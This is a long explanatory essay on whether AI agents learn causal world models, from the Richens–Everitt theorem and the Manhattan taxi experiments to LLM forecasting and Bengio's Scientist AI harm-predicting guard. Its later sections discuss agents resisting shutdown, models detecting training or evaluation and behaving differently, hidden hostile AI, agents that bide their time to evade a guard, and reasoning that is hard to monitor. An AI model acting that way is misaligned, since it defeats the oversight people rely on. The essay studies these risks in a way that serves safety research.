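Setting one variable to a fixed value removes its term from the product and leaves the other terms the same. Anyone with the diagram and the probabilities can therefore calculate the result of any intervention.

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that still decides well after interventions. Each intervention changes a variable regardless of the others' values, for example by fixing its value, adding a constant or swapping yes and no. Interventions can also be mixtures, such as a change that happens with 30% probability. The agent is told what has changed but can't practise under the new conditions. Its regret, δ, is how far its average score falls short of the best possible.

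If the agent has no regret under any such mixture, its decisions alone determine the whole diagram and all the probabilities for the variables that influence the score. If its regret is small, they determine an approximation, which may miss weak causal links and has errors that grow in proportion to δ. Richens and Everitt also show the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to keep regret small.

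The proof works by trying different mixtures on the agent and noting where its decision changes. The invented hospital with 1,000 asthma patients can illustrate this. Suppose an agent bets on whether each patient will survive and gets a point when it is right. An observer tells it that nobody will get intensive care, and that with probability q an unrelated accident will kill the patient. If s is the survival rate without intensive care, the patient survives with probability (1 − q) × s. The agent should bet on survival while this exceeds one half, so it should switch its bet at

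q = 1 − 1 / (2s).

In world A, where 75% survive without intensive care, the best agent switches at 33%. In world B, where 95% survive without it, the best agent switches at 47%. The observer can calculate the survival rate from the switching point, even though the agent never states it. Repeating the exercise with everyone in intensive care gives the survival rate with care, and the difference between the two rates is the effect of the care. An agent with a little regret may switch slightly too early or too late. If δ is 0.02 points per patient, the observer's estimate of the 75% survival rate will be off by at most about 1.5 percentage points.

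### Why one set of records falls short

The theorem requires that the best decision depend on the state of the world, since otherwise an agent could succeed by always doing the same thing. It also excludes rare, finely balanced worlds, such as one where a variable affects how much the score varies but not its average. The diagram must include all common causes of its variables, although the agent doesn't have to observe them.

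Another assumption is that the agent's decision doesn't affect the world it is scored on. This holds for a doctor who ranks patients by risk but not for one who treats them. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extended the result to agents whose actions change their surroundings.

The theorem's most demanding assumption is that the agent does well after interventions on every variable. A predictor with a high AUC on new patients from the same hospital has passed a much weaker test, because nobody has intervened on any variable. In the invented hospital, an agent that met the assumption would have to switch its bet at 33% in world A and 47% in world B. The two worlds produce identical records, so no training method can produce that difference from the records.

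Richens and Everitt make the same point with two variables. With enough records, a model can learn exactly how often a disease and a symptom occur together, but the records generally don't show which causes the other. If the disease causes the symptom, a painkiller that removes the symptom won't affect the disease. A model that has learned only how often the two occur together could wrongly predict that the painkiller will cure the disease.

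Richens and Everitt also give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. To rank these patients by risk without experimenting on them, the doctor must know roughly how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. They conclude that a medical AI with the same ability must have learned a similar causal model.

This conclusion is right, but it doesn't give a hospital a reason to trust a particular AI. The hospital would first need to know that the AI has low regret after interventions, which requires testing it after interventions. A hospital with those results would already know much of what it hoped to learn from the theorem.

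Large language models may have an advantage over a hospital's predictor because their training text includes textbooks and trial reports. These describe what happened when people intervened, so the models may have learned about some effects from them. The theorem doesn't settle whether they have, and Richens and Everitt caution that rewarding an agent in many environments may not be enough if its training data don't reveal the causes.

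### Agents that pursue goals over many steps

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for agents that act repeatedly. The proof assumes that the world has a finite number of states, the agent can see which state it is in, the rules never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Here a world model is the probability P of reaching each state after taking a given action in the current one. A goal of depth n is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences.

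Suppose an agent's chance of achieving any such goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine every P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If an action works half the time, a perfect agent with goals of depth 51 must encode its success rate to within 10 percentage points, and one with goals of depth 5,001 must encode it to within one point. An agent that succeeds half as often as the best one must still be within 14 points at a depth of 51. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If an action has a 1% chance of causing harm, the error at a depth of 51 can reach two points, so even a perfect agent may treat the harm as impossible.

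The proof uses either-or goals. For example, a robot might push a door that opens 70% of the time. An observer lets the robot choose between two goals: the door opens at most k times in 100 pushes, or it opens more than k times. The robot should choose "more than k" when k is 50 and "at most k" when k is 90. It will switch when k is close to 70, which reveals how often the door opens.

Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method in a simulated world with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered world models still had a low average error. The agents had learned from records of random actions, so their data had the overlap that hospital records often lack. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to less capable agents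 and to agents that see only part of their surroundings.

These results show that an agent's choices contain the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses that information to plan. They also don't apply to an agent whose goals concern only the next step. Richens and colleagues constructed one that acts optimally whatever the probabilities are, so we can learn nothing about them from its choices. Even an agent that handles every goal in a fixed environment may not have learned which of two simultaneous changes caused the other. Adapting to a changed environment takes more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

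### Taxi routes through Manhattan

The theorems describe what very capable agents must have learned, but a model can also predict well without being that capable. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied this by training transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "south-west", and the models learned to predict the next direction.

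They trained separate models on three kinds of route through the city: the shortest route for each trip, near-shortest routes found after randomly altering the lengths of the streets, and random walks. Every model gave valid routes for at least 96% of new trips, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues then made the models take detours. They sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one, and the model had to continue from there. They closed no streets, and a legal route to the destination always remained.

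| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Near-shortest | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

*Share of routes that were valid, by how often a random turn replaced the model's own*

Trips in the training data for shortest routes average roughly 40 directions. Replacing 1% of turns would put a detour in about a third of trips of that length, and about a third of trips failed. A single unexpected turn therefore seems to have been enough to ruin most routes.

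The model trained on random walks probably did better because its training routes included all kinds of turns, whatever the taxi's destination. In the shortest routes, nearly every taxi at a given corner with a given destination went the same way, a problem called lack of overlap. The random-walk model also had more data, with 91 million routes compared with 2.9 million for the shortest-route model. But the near-shortest model, with 31 million routes and a network the same size as the random-walk model's, did even worse than the shortest-route model. The variety of turns therefore seems to have mattered more than the number of routes.

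Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello. A model trained on artificially generated games played almost perfectly after forced moves, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. Experts avoid bad moves, so their games contain few examples of what happens after a bad move.

A test that checks only whether the next move is legal can miss such failures. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in over 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

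A stricter test checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after two different routes that reach the same corner and have the same destination. Out of a perfect 1, the shortest-route model scored 0.10 and the random-walk model scored 0.50. The map that Vafa and colleagues drew from the random-walk model's directions included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. They concluded that even this model was far from having learned the real map.

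That conclusion now looks wrong. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map in the random-walk model's internal activity. They could identify 99.6% of the intersections from this activity with at least 90% accuracy. They also altered the activity to represent the taxi at a corner next to its destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the model's next turn on at least one trip was the one that would reach the destination from that corner. The model was therefore using the map to choose its turns.

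Beckmann and colleagues traced the model's mistakes to errors in tracking its position. The model stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity, and when the pattern for the current intersection is weak, the pattern for another can override it. This happened more often on long trips. In the test that produced the strange map, the destination was typically 32 moves away, compared with nine in training, and the model made an illegal turn on 8.5% of trips. Strengthening the correct pattern or removing the interference prevented many of these errors.

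Beckmann and colleagues analysed in detail only the random-walk model, which had handled most detours well, so their work doesn't show that the more fragile models also had good maps. It does establish that bad directions aren't enough to infer that a model lacks a world model. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) also reports large gains on the taxi task from using networks with more layers, so some of the failures may be specific to the original models. But an accurate internal map is little use to a passenger if the model loses track of its location and gives directions that don't work.

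Medical records resemble the shortest-route data more than the random-walk data, because doctors try to choose the best treatment for each patient. In *From Static Risk to Dynamic Disease Trajectories*, Feng, Guo and colleagues (2026) review models that predict the course of a patient's illness, including transformers trained on health records. They warn that such models can fail to separate the biology of a disease from the behaviour of doctors. A forecast could then be wrong when a patient gets a treatment that similar patients rarely get, much as the predicted routes were wrong after a detour.

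### Orbits without gravity

In the taxi experiments, a model that had learned every street could in principle give directions after any detour. Physics provides a harder test, because a model can predict a planet's path without knowing what makes it move. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) uses two astronomers' work to explain the difference. Johannes Kepler described the shape of the planets' orbits, while Isaac Newton found the law of gravity that produces them:

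F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

Kepler's ellipse is enough to predict where an undisturbed planet will be next year. But if half of the sun's mass vanished, a planet on a circular orbit would leave the solar system. An astronomer could work this out from Newton's law, but not from the shape of the old orbit.

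Vafa and co-authors trained a transformer on planetary orbits to see which kind of knowledge it would acquire. Their test, described in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), gives a trained model a small amount of new information and examines how it extrapolates. If the orbit model had learned Newton's mechanics, it should have needed only a little further training to predict the forces on the planets. It predicted the planets' paths very accurately, but the forces it predicted were wrong. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted those forces, they got a nonsensical law. According to *From Kepler to Newton*, the failure persisted with up to 20 billion tokens (small units of input) of training data.

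The taxi reanalysis is a reason for some caution, because the orbit model might contain information about gravity in a form that the additional training didn't reach. However, models that did better on this kind of test also did better when the researchers trained them for new tasks that depended on the same mechanics. So even if the orbit model contained the law of gravity, it could not readily apply that law to a new question.

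### Asking language models how experiments will turn out

Language models allow a more direct test, because researchers can describe an experiment in words and ask the model to predict the result. A 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, summarised in *AI Forecasting*, did this with 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, covering 476 effects and 105,165 participants. GPT-4 simulated how people would answer after reading the material shown to each group. The predicted effect was the difference between the groups' simulated answers.

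GPT-4's predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects, which equalled or beat human forecasters. Its accuracy remained high for unpublished studies that could not have been in its training data, so it had not simply memorised the results. The version published in *Nature*, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants, and many of its studies came out after GPT-4's training data ended.

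This is good evidence that a model trained largely on text can predict some effects of interventions. But a correlation doesn't show whether the predicted effects are the right size, since doubling them all would leave the correlation unchanged. The task also suits a language model unusually well, because the intervention is something people read, the outcome is how they answer a question, and text contains many examples of people reacting to what they have read.

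Vaccination campaigns are a harder test because they try to change what people do. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, a manuscript from December 2026, reports language models' predictions for two field experiments that promoted covid-19 vaccination, in rural Ghana and in Sweden. Some models were used as released, and others were trained further on a larger collection of data. Their predicted vaccination rates were wrong by up to 75 percentage points, whereas guessing 50% for every group would have been wrong by at most 50. The predicted effects of the campaigns varied erratically in size and direction.

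Leaked answers can't explain the failure, because seeing the results during training should have improved the models' predictions. It isn't clear why they did so much worse than GPT-4 had done on survey experiments. One possible reason is that getting vaccinated takes more than answering a question. It may also matter that people in rural Ghana probably write much less of the text that models learn from than Americans do.

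The researchers also trained models on pilot data from the experiments. In Sweden, where a questionnaire had recorded people's attitudes to vaccination, these models could predict who would get vaccinated, which made estimates of the campaign's effect up to 15% more precise. Logistic regression on the same questions did about as well, so a small transparent model could have replaced the language model. The researchers conclude that models can reproduce observed outcomes without learning how interventions change them.

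Neither campaign tests whether a language model can predict what a drug does to the body. The trial of AI Consult doesn't test this either, because it measured whether a model's advice helped patients, not whether the model could predict how much the advice would help.

### Using a language model without trusting its causal judgement

The precision gain in Sweden illustrates a safer use for these models. Before a trial begins, a language model predicts each participant's outcome, f, from what is known about them. Researchers then subtract the prediction from the actual outcome, Y, and compare the two groups:

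effect ≈ average of (Y − f) in the treated group − average of (Y − f) in the control group.

Because treatment was assigned at random, f should have the same average in both groups, apart from random variation. So even a very poor prediction can't bias the result, though it can add noise. A good prediction reduces noise by accounting for differences between people that have nothing to do with the treatment. If f explains 15% of the variation in outcomes, a trial with 850 people is about as precise as one with 1,000 people and no predictions.

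*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) uses a refined version that keeps the estimate unbiased and doesn't lose precision in moderate or large samples. A language model can help because it can read text, such as a scientific abstract, that ordinary statistical models can't easily handle. In one case study, a model predicted which papers would be cited most. The researchers don't need to know how it made these predictions, because random assignment justifies the causal conclusion.

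### Forecasting events and forecasting effects

In contrast to the failures with vaccination, AI now predicts ordinary events well. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters from the forecasting platform Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals scored 0.26 points more per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by about 20 points. The questions concerned events that had not yet happened, so the answers could not have been in the bots' training data.

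Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed them by about 12 points. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concludes that the gap has probably closed on a different set of questions.

These forecasts take into account whatever people are likely to do. A bot can correctly predict a country's vaccination rate without knowing how much a payment of 20 dollars would raise it. Asking what will happen if someone takes a particular action doesn't solve this. Suppose that half of all winters bring severe flu. In a severe winter, there is an 80% chance that the government declares an emergency and a 60% chance that deaths exceed 10,000. In a mild winter, the chances are 10% and 5%. Even if the declaration makes no difference to deaths, a perfect forecaster will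 give a 54% chance of more than 10,000 deaths if there is a declaration and 15% if there isn't. An official who took the difference as the effect of the declaration would wrongly conclude that declaring an emergency causes deaths.

A question about the result of a randomised trial avoids this problem, because the result is an estimate of an effect. Forecasting platforms could ask bots and doctors about ongoing trials, as long as nobody has seen the results. The VASSPR trial of early vasopressin would have made a good question in September 2026. A model that relied on the OVISS study would have wrongly predicted fewer deaths.

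A fair test would need many such trials and a simple baseline. Someone who always predicted "no clear difference in deaths" would have been right about VASSPR, VASST and VANISH. A model that can't beat that baseline over dozens of trials shouldn't influence the choice of treatment, even if it forecasts elections or car sales well.

### Reading what a model has learned

Trials are slow, so researchers would like to look inside a model to see what it represents about the consequences of an action. Beckmann and colleagues could do this for the taxi model because they had the real map of Manhattan to compare it with, but nobody has a similar reference for everything a large language model might have learned about medicine.

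Newer tools translate a language model's internal activity into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use two copies of the model. One copy turns a pattern of activity into a short text, and the other tries to reconstruct the pattern from that text alone. Training rewards both copies for a close reconstruction, so the text has to carry information about the pattern.

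In tests of Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, this method sometimes revealed internal activity indicating that the model was being evaluated, although the model's answers didn't mention this. But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being accurate or readable, so a description could sound plausible and still be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their examples with other methods.

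Another tool, the J++ lens, picks out concepts that a model uses partway through its calculations. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that it finds intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did, though they present this work as preliminary.

Such tools might eventually show why a model predicts that a drug will work. The prediction could be based on a trial report in its training data, on what it has learned about how the body responds to the drug, or on records in which patients who got the drug early did better. A doctor should give these very different weight. Asking the model for its reasons is not a reliable substitute for such tools, because its written reasoning can leave out much of what determined the prediction.

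Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this problem is growing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team at Anthropic has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely, which has proved difficult, and towards tools that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic already uses some of these tools to monitor its models, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

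Even a perfect reading of a model would reveal only what it had learned, which might be false. In the orbit model, it might have revealed the nonsensical law of gravity. Richens and Everitt suggest that people could extract causal models from highly capable agents and use them to understand systems that scientists can't yet explain. Researchers could treat such a model as a source of hypotheses. If it implied that a drug helps only patients with a certain blood result, a trial could compare the drug's effect in patients with and without that result.

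## A proposal to guard powerful AI with a predictor of harm

If an AI system learned a good enough causal model of the world, people could use it to check other AI systems' actions in advance. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed such a system, called Scientist AI. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if the probability was too high.

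The proposal responds to the spread of AI agents, which plan and act on their own, for example by writing and running software. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that a capable agent with almost any goal may try to stop people from switching it off, and that people could lose control of it. They divide agency into intelligence, goals and the means to act. The proposed Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and its only output would be probabilities.

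### Theories, averages and a fast network

The first part of a Scientist AI, the world model, proposes theories that explain the data through causes and effects. The theories consist of statements in ordinary language, mathematics or code. Each theory T gets a weight that depends on how short it is and how well it predicts the data:

P(T | data) ∝ 2^(−length of T in bits) × P(data | T).

An extra bit of length therefore halves a theory's weight. The probability of harm is the weighted average over all the theories:

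P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(T | data) × P(harm | action, T).

Suppose two theories fit the data equally well. The first gives an action a 0.1% chance of causing harm. The second, which is three bits longer, gives it a 20% chance. The theories' weights are 8/9 and 1/9, so the average is 2.3%, and a guard with a threshold of 1% would block the action. A network trained in the usual way might settle on the first theory and approve the action.

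Nobody can compute the average over every possible theory, so the second part, the inference network, learns to approximate it. The network can train on artificial cases generated from the theories. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go, whose rules fit on a page. Playing well takes a large network, but the network can learn from games a computer generates from the rules. More computing power brings the network closer to the correct average, though it can still miss a good theory that nobody has thought of. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have tried these methods only on short theories in particular fields.

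In the terms used for hospital models, the proposal joins a readable causal model to an opaque predictor. Bengio and colleagues expect the theories to be readable because short theories made of simple mechanisms get the most weight. They accept that the network's quick answers will often be hard to interpret, and want users to be able to ask for increasingly detailed explanations.

A mathematical guarantee is possible but demanding. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), an earlier paper by Bengio and co-authors, proves that with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds

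max over theories of [P(T | data) × P(harm | action, T)] / (δ × P(true theory)),

where P(true theory) is the true theory's weight before any data. Suppose this is one in a thousand and δ is 5%. To guarantee a chance of harm below 1%, a guard would have to block any action that is certain to do harm under even one theory with a weight above one in two million. A theory of anything complicated would start with far less weight than one in a thousand, which would make the guard stricter still. The true theory also has to be among the candidates.

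### What LawZero has published

Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to develop Scientist AI. LawZero started in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. It has since received 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components of the system at scale.

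Its most detailed publication on the design is a safety argument from the same month, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The paper sets out conditions that the predictor and its training must meet and proves what follows from them. One condition is that a program first rewrites the training data so that, for example, "the Earth is flat" becomes "this website stated in 2025 that the Earth is flat". The predictor then has to estimate separately whether the claim is true, which should keep it from just imitating what people say. The paper specifies what this rewriting must achieve but doesn't provide a finished algorithm for it.

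LawZero has also published experiments on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion adjustable weights. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence that was. The models identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. Because developers use one of these disturbances in training, the researchers discuss whether a model could detect that it is being trained. This matters for safety because a model that can detect training could behave differently once people start to use it. These experiments don't test Scientist AI's ability to predict harm.

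### Who usually takes this action, and when

In the formula for the average, "harm given the action" could mean either an ordinary prediction, based on cases in which somebody took the action, or a prediction under intervention.

Suppose a company has 1,000 servers, each with an old backup. Engineers delete an old backup only after checking for a second copy, but they occasionally make a mistake. A server loses no data while its old backup remains.

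| | Second copy exists | No second copy | All servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Old backups that engineers deleted | 400 | 4 | 404 |
| Data losses after those deletions | 4 (1%) | 2 (50%) | 6 (1.5%) |
| Losses if someone deleted every old backup | 8 | 100 | 108 (10.8%) |

An AI agent now proposes to delete the old backup on a server it has not checked. A predictor that conditions on the deletion infers that a careful engineer was probably at work, because 99% of past deletions were on servers with a second copy. It puts the risk at 1.5%, and a guard with a 5% threshold approves. The real risk for a server chosen without checking is 10.8%. With c for the circumstances, here whether a second copy exists, the two quantities are

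P(harm | action) = Σ P(c | action) × P(harm | action, c),

P(harm | do(action)) = Σ P(c) × P(harm | action, c),

where "do" means that somebody makes the action happen whatever the circumstances. This is confounding again, and it can also make a useful action look dangerous. Engineers usually disconnect a computer from the network because someone has broken into it. A predictor that conditioned on the disconnection would expect stolen data, and the guard might block the step that would stop the theft.

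The guard should still consider what a proposal reveals about the agent. If hacked agents are more likely to propose deleting backups, the proposal is evidence that this agent has been hacked. The guard should therefore estimate P(harm | proposal, do(action)), which treats the proposal as an observation and the deletion as an intervention.

The 2026 paper makes the right kind of comparison. It requires the predictor to answer "do" questions, and its guard compares the log-odds of harm in the given context if the system releases an answer with the log-odds if the system withholds it. For an agent's actions, the comparison would be with a cautious default. Because the guard uses log-odds, a limit of 0.5 would block an answer that raised the risk from 1% to 2% (an increase of 0.70) but allow one that raised it from 40% to 50% (0.41), even though the second adds ten times as many percentage points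 of risk. Small increases can also accumulate. If 100 answers each add 0.05 to the log-odds, a risk of 0.01% becomes about 1.5%. Bengio and colleagues accept that a limit on single answers doesn't control the total, which developers must check separately.

Even when a Scientist AI is asked the right question, the data may not determine the answer. In the two-worlds example, identical hospital records were compatible with a 25% risk of death without intensive care and with a 5% risk. A Scientist AI would keep both theories and report an average, which is better than choosing one without saying so. But the weights would depend entirely on the theories' lengths. If the two were equally long, the average would be 15%. If the theory predicting a 25% risk were four bits longer, the average would be about 6%, and if it were four bits shorter, about 24%. A theory's length depends on the language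 it is written in, and the 2025 proposal leaves the choice of language open.

### When the predictor is a language model

In the short term, Bengio and colleagues would adapt existing language models as guards. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) explains why conditioning is especially awkward for such models. It treats a language model as a predictor of the text that would end up in its training data. A prompt then gives the model the information that a certain text exists, and the model infers the circumstances most likely to have produced it. For example, if the text reports that someone finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the model will infer that the treasure was probably already there yesterday, even though finding it doesn't cause it to be there.

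When GPT-3.5 was given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it continued with an explanation that no single solution exists. When the same title was labelled as a technical report from ARC, a research group that works on the problem, the model wrote an introduction that presented the report as a full solution. The label changed what sort of author the text seemed to have, but it didn't make the model any better at research.

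Very unlikely prompts are more dangerous. Suppose human researchers have a one in a million chance of producing a paper with a complete solution this year, and there is a one in 10,000 chance that a hidden, hostile AI exists, which would have a 10% chance of publishing such a paper. The hostile AI is then ten times as likely to be the source, and a perfect predictor asked to continue the paper would mostly write what a hostile AI would write. Hubinger and colleagues note that the model might instead predict text from a world in which research is further ahead, which would be less worrying. They suggest asking only for what humans would write, attaching dates and web addresses to the training text, and perhaps removing the information that makes the prompt implausible.

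A language model used as a guard could make a similar mistake about the deleted backup. Much of the writing about deleting backups might come from tutorials, where nothing goes wrong, or from accident reports, where something has. The model's estimate would then depend on whether the agent's proposal read more like a tutorial or an accident report. Telling the model that the agent's action is an intervention might help, but only if the model has learned what an intervention is.

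### Forecasts that change the outcome

Even a guard with a perfect causal model has to deal with the effects of its own forecasts, which can be self-fulfilling, as some are in medicine. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the published forecast of failure is below 50%, and a 95% chance if it is higher, because customers then withdraw their money. Forecasts of 5% and 95% would both be correct, so accuracy alone can't determine which to publish. If the government rescued any bank with a forecast above 50%, there might be no correct forecast.

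The 2026 paper writes the condition for a consistent forecast q as

q = P(outcome | do(publish q)).

If several values satisfy the condition, a separate program chooses between them by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the value with the lowest risk of harm. If none does, the program can publish the value that comes closest. However, whoever writes the rules has some control over whether the bank fails.

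The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a different remedy, the counterfactual oracle. A chance device determines whether each forecast is hidden from everyone. The system later gets a score for its accuracy only if the forecast was hidden, so it can't improve its score by influencing readers. The best it can do is predict what will happen if nobody sees the forecast. Randomness matters here, as it does in a randomised trial, because if people hid forecasts only in calm times, the system would learn to predict calm times.

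This remedy has drawbacks. If the device hides 1% of forecasts, only 100 of every 10,000 are scored, and people get no answer in those 100 cases. The forecasts people read describe what would happen if nobody read them, so a flood forecast would include deaths that its warning might prevent. The problem is worse for a guard. To score a prediction that an action will do harm, somebody has to let the action go ahead without the guard's verdict, at least occasionally, and that is unacceptable if the harm could be catastrophic.

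To avoid hiding its real forecasts, Scientist AI would train only on a fixed set of past data and never be scored on the effects of its answers. Users could still ask what would happen if someone deleted the answer immediately. Bengio and colleagues warn that such a question must not contradict the data, because the probability of an outcome given an impossible condition is zero divided by zero, so any answer would count as correct. As a backup, they propose a second copy of the system that checks whether revealing the first copy's answer could do harm.

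### No trial of catastrophes

A hospital can test an alert by showing it for half of its patients and comparing deaths, but nobody can test a guard this way, because half of all powerful AI agents would have to run without one and might cause catastrophes. Waiting for a track record wouldn't work either. If a guard approves n actions and none causes a catastrophe, the 95% upper confidence limit on the catastrophe rate is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million approvals without a catastrophe. The calculation also assumes that later actions resemble earlier ones, but an agent that hid its aims could wait for a better opportunity.

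Researchers can run trials on minor harms, for example by letting an agent delete backups on copies of servers. These trials are worth running because they would catch a guard that treats the probability of harm given an action as the probability that the action causes harm. Researchers would still have to judge whether a guard that passed would also detect a slow attempt to escape human control.

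Bengio and colleagues offer a theorem where a trial is impossible. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guard would raise the risk of a specified harm by more than a chosen amount. They then group all possible predictors by how well they do on the training objective, and prove that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R,

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The proof takes a few lines, but Bengio and colleagues say that neither number is directly computable in practice.

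Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a great harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guard oversees a mental-health chatbot, and serious harm to 100 users requires the guard to miss 100 dangerous moments with each user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one predictor in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000. They present this as an illustration and don't assume independence in the theorem.

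The illustration is misleading because one misconception can produce thousands of mistakes. A guard that conditions on deletions underestimates the risk on every unchecked server. A guard that mistook flattery for support could miss all 10,000 dangerous moments. If 1% of predictors had that misconception, R would be at least 1%. Good training should make such misconceptions rarer, but then the argument depends much more on how well training works than on how unlikely coincidences are.

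The theorem also measures danger by an average over theories, which may differ from the true danger. If the data give no hint of a hazard, a predictor can count as safe and still approve a disastrous action. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They suggest searching for dangerous predictors among those that do equally well in training. This search could refute the claim that R is small by finding many such predictors, but it could not prove the claim.

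### Whether a predictor without goals would stay that way

A system rewarded for accurate forecasts over many years might learn to make the world easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues try to prevent this by training on fixed data and giving the system no memory between questions. They add that a hidden agenda would make a theory longer, which reduces the theory's weight by a factor of 1,024 for ten extra bits. This penalty applies to agendas written into the theories but does not directly control goals that could arise in the network's own weights. The 2026 paper argues that such a goal would have to show up in the system's explanations or cause a coordinated pattern of errors, which the theorem makes unlikely if its assumptions hold.

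People could also supply the goal by repeatedly asking the predictor what an agent would do next, taking the actions it predicts and reporting the results back to it. The person and the predictor together would be an agent, even if the predictor still had no goals. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on further guards, security and law.

Testing raises a less obvious problem. To keep the predictor indifferent to outcomes, the 2026 paper forbids developers from choosing between versions by the consequences of using them, but randomised trials are meant for making that kind of choice. A single comparison of two guards would exert little selection pressure, but a company that kept whichever version did best every month could gradually select one that influenced its own results. The paper allows developers to add observed outcomes to the data for a later training run, but those outcomes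 would lack overlap, because nobody would see what the blocked actions would have done.

### Whether people could check the guard's reasons

Under the 2026 design, the predictor can return its answer with a list of statements and the probability it assigns to each. This could be more useful than the SHAP lists that doctors see. If the list for the backup included "engineers who delete old backups rarely lose data", a reviewer could object that those engineers had checked for a second copy. A SHAP list might show only that the kind of action had lowered the score.

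The statements must also match what the system has learned. Hubinger and colleagues describe a well-known puzzle about a predictor trained on pictures from a security camera. The predictor could forecast that the camera will show a diamond in its vault, whether the diamond is there or a thief has put a screen in front of the lens. Researchers want to find out what the predictor has learned about the diamond itself. Bengio and colleagues address this by having the predictor estimate whether claims are true, separately from whether people make them, and by penalising explanations whose probabilities are inconsistent. This solves only part of the problem because, as they concede, the network could contain information that never appears in words.

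Critics doubt that the guard could keep up with the agent. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a filter can't reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful system. The 2025 proposal itself says that the guard must be at least as capable as the agent, so critics ask why anyone should use the untrusted agent at all. The proposal's best reply is that companies may build agents regardless, so society may need a guard even if it would be wiser to do without the agents. The guard's cost therefore matters, because a company in a hurry may not want to run a second system as large as the first.

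*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves more generally that for some policies, even precisely worded ones, no program can block every forbidden output of a language model and pass every permitted one. This rules out a perfect guard for those policies, but it doesn't show how often a guard would be wrong. Scientist AI is meant only to keep an estimated risk below a threshold.

*AI Safety* (2026) recommends using Scientist AI as one layer of protection, alongside independent verification and operational controls. If an agent proposed a software update, for example, the predictor would estimate the risks beforehand. Engineers could also install the update on a few randomly chosen machines, compare them with the rest and reverse it if something went wrong. This randomised trial would work even if the predictor's theories were mistaken, provided that the harm appeared quickly and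 could be undone.
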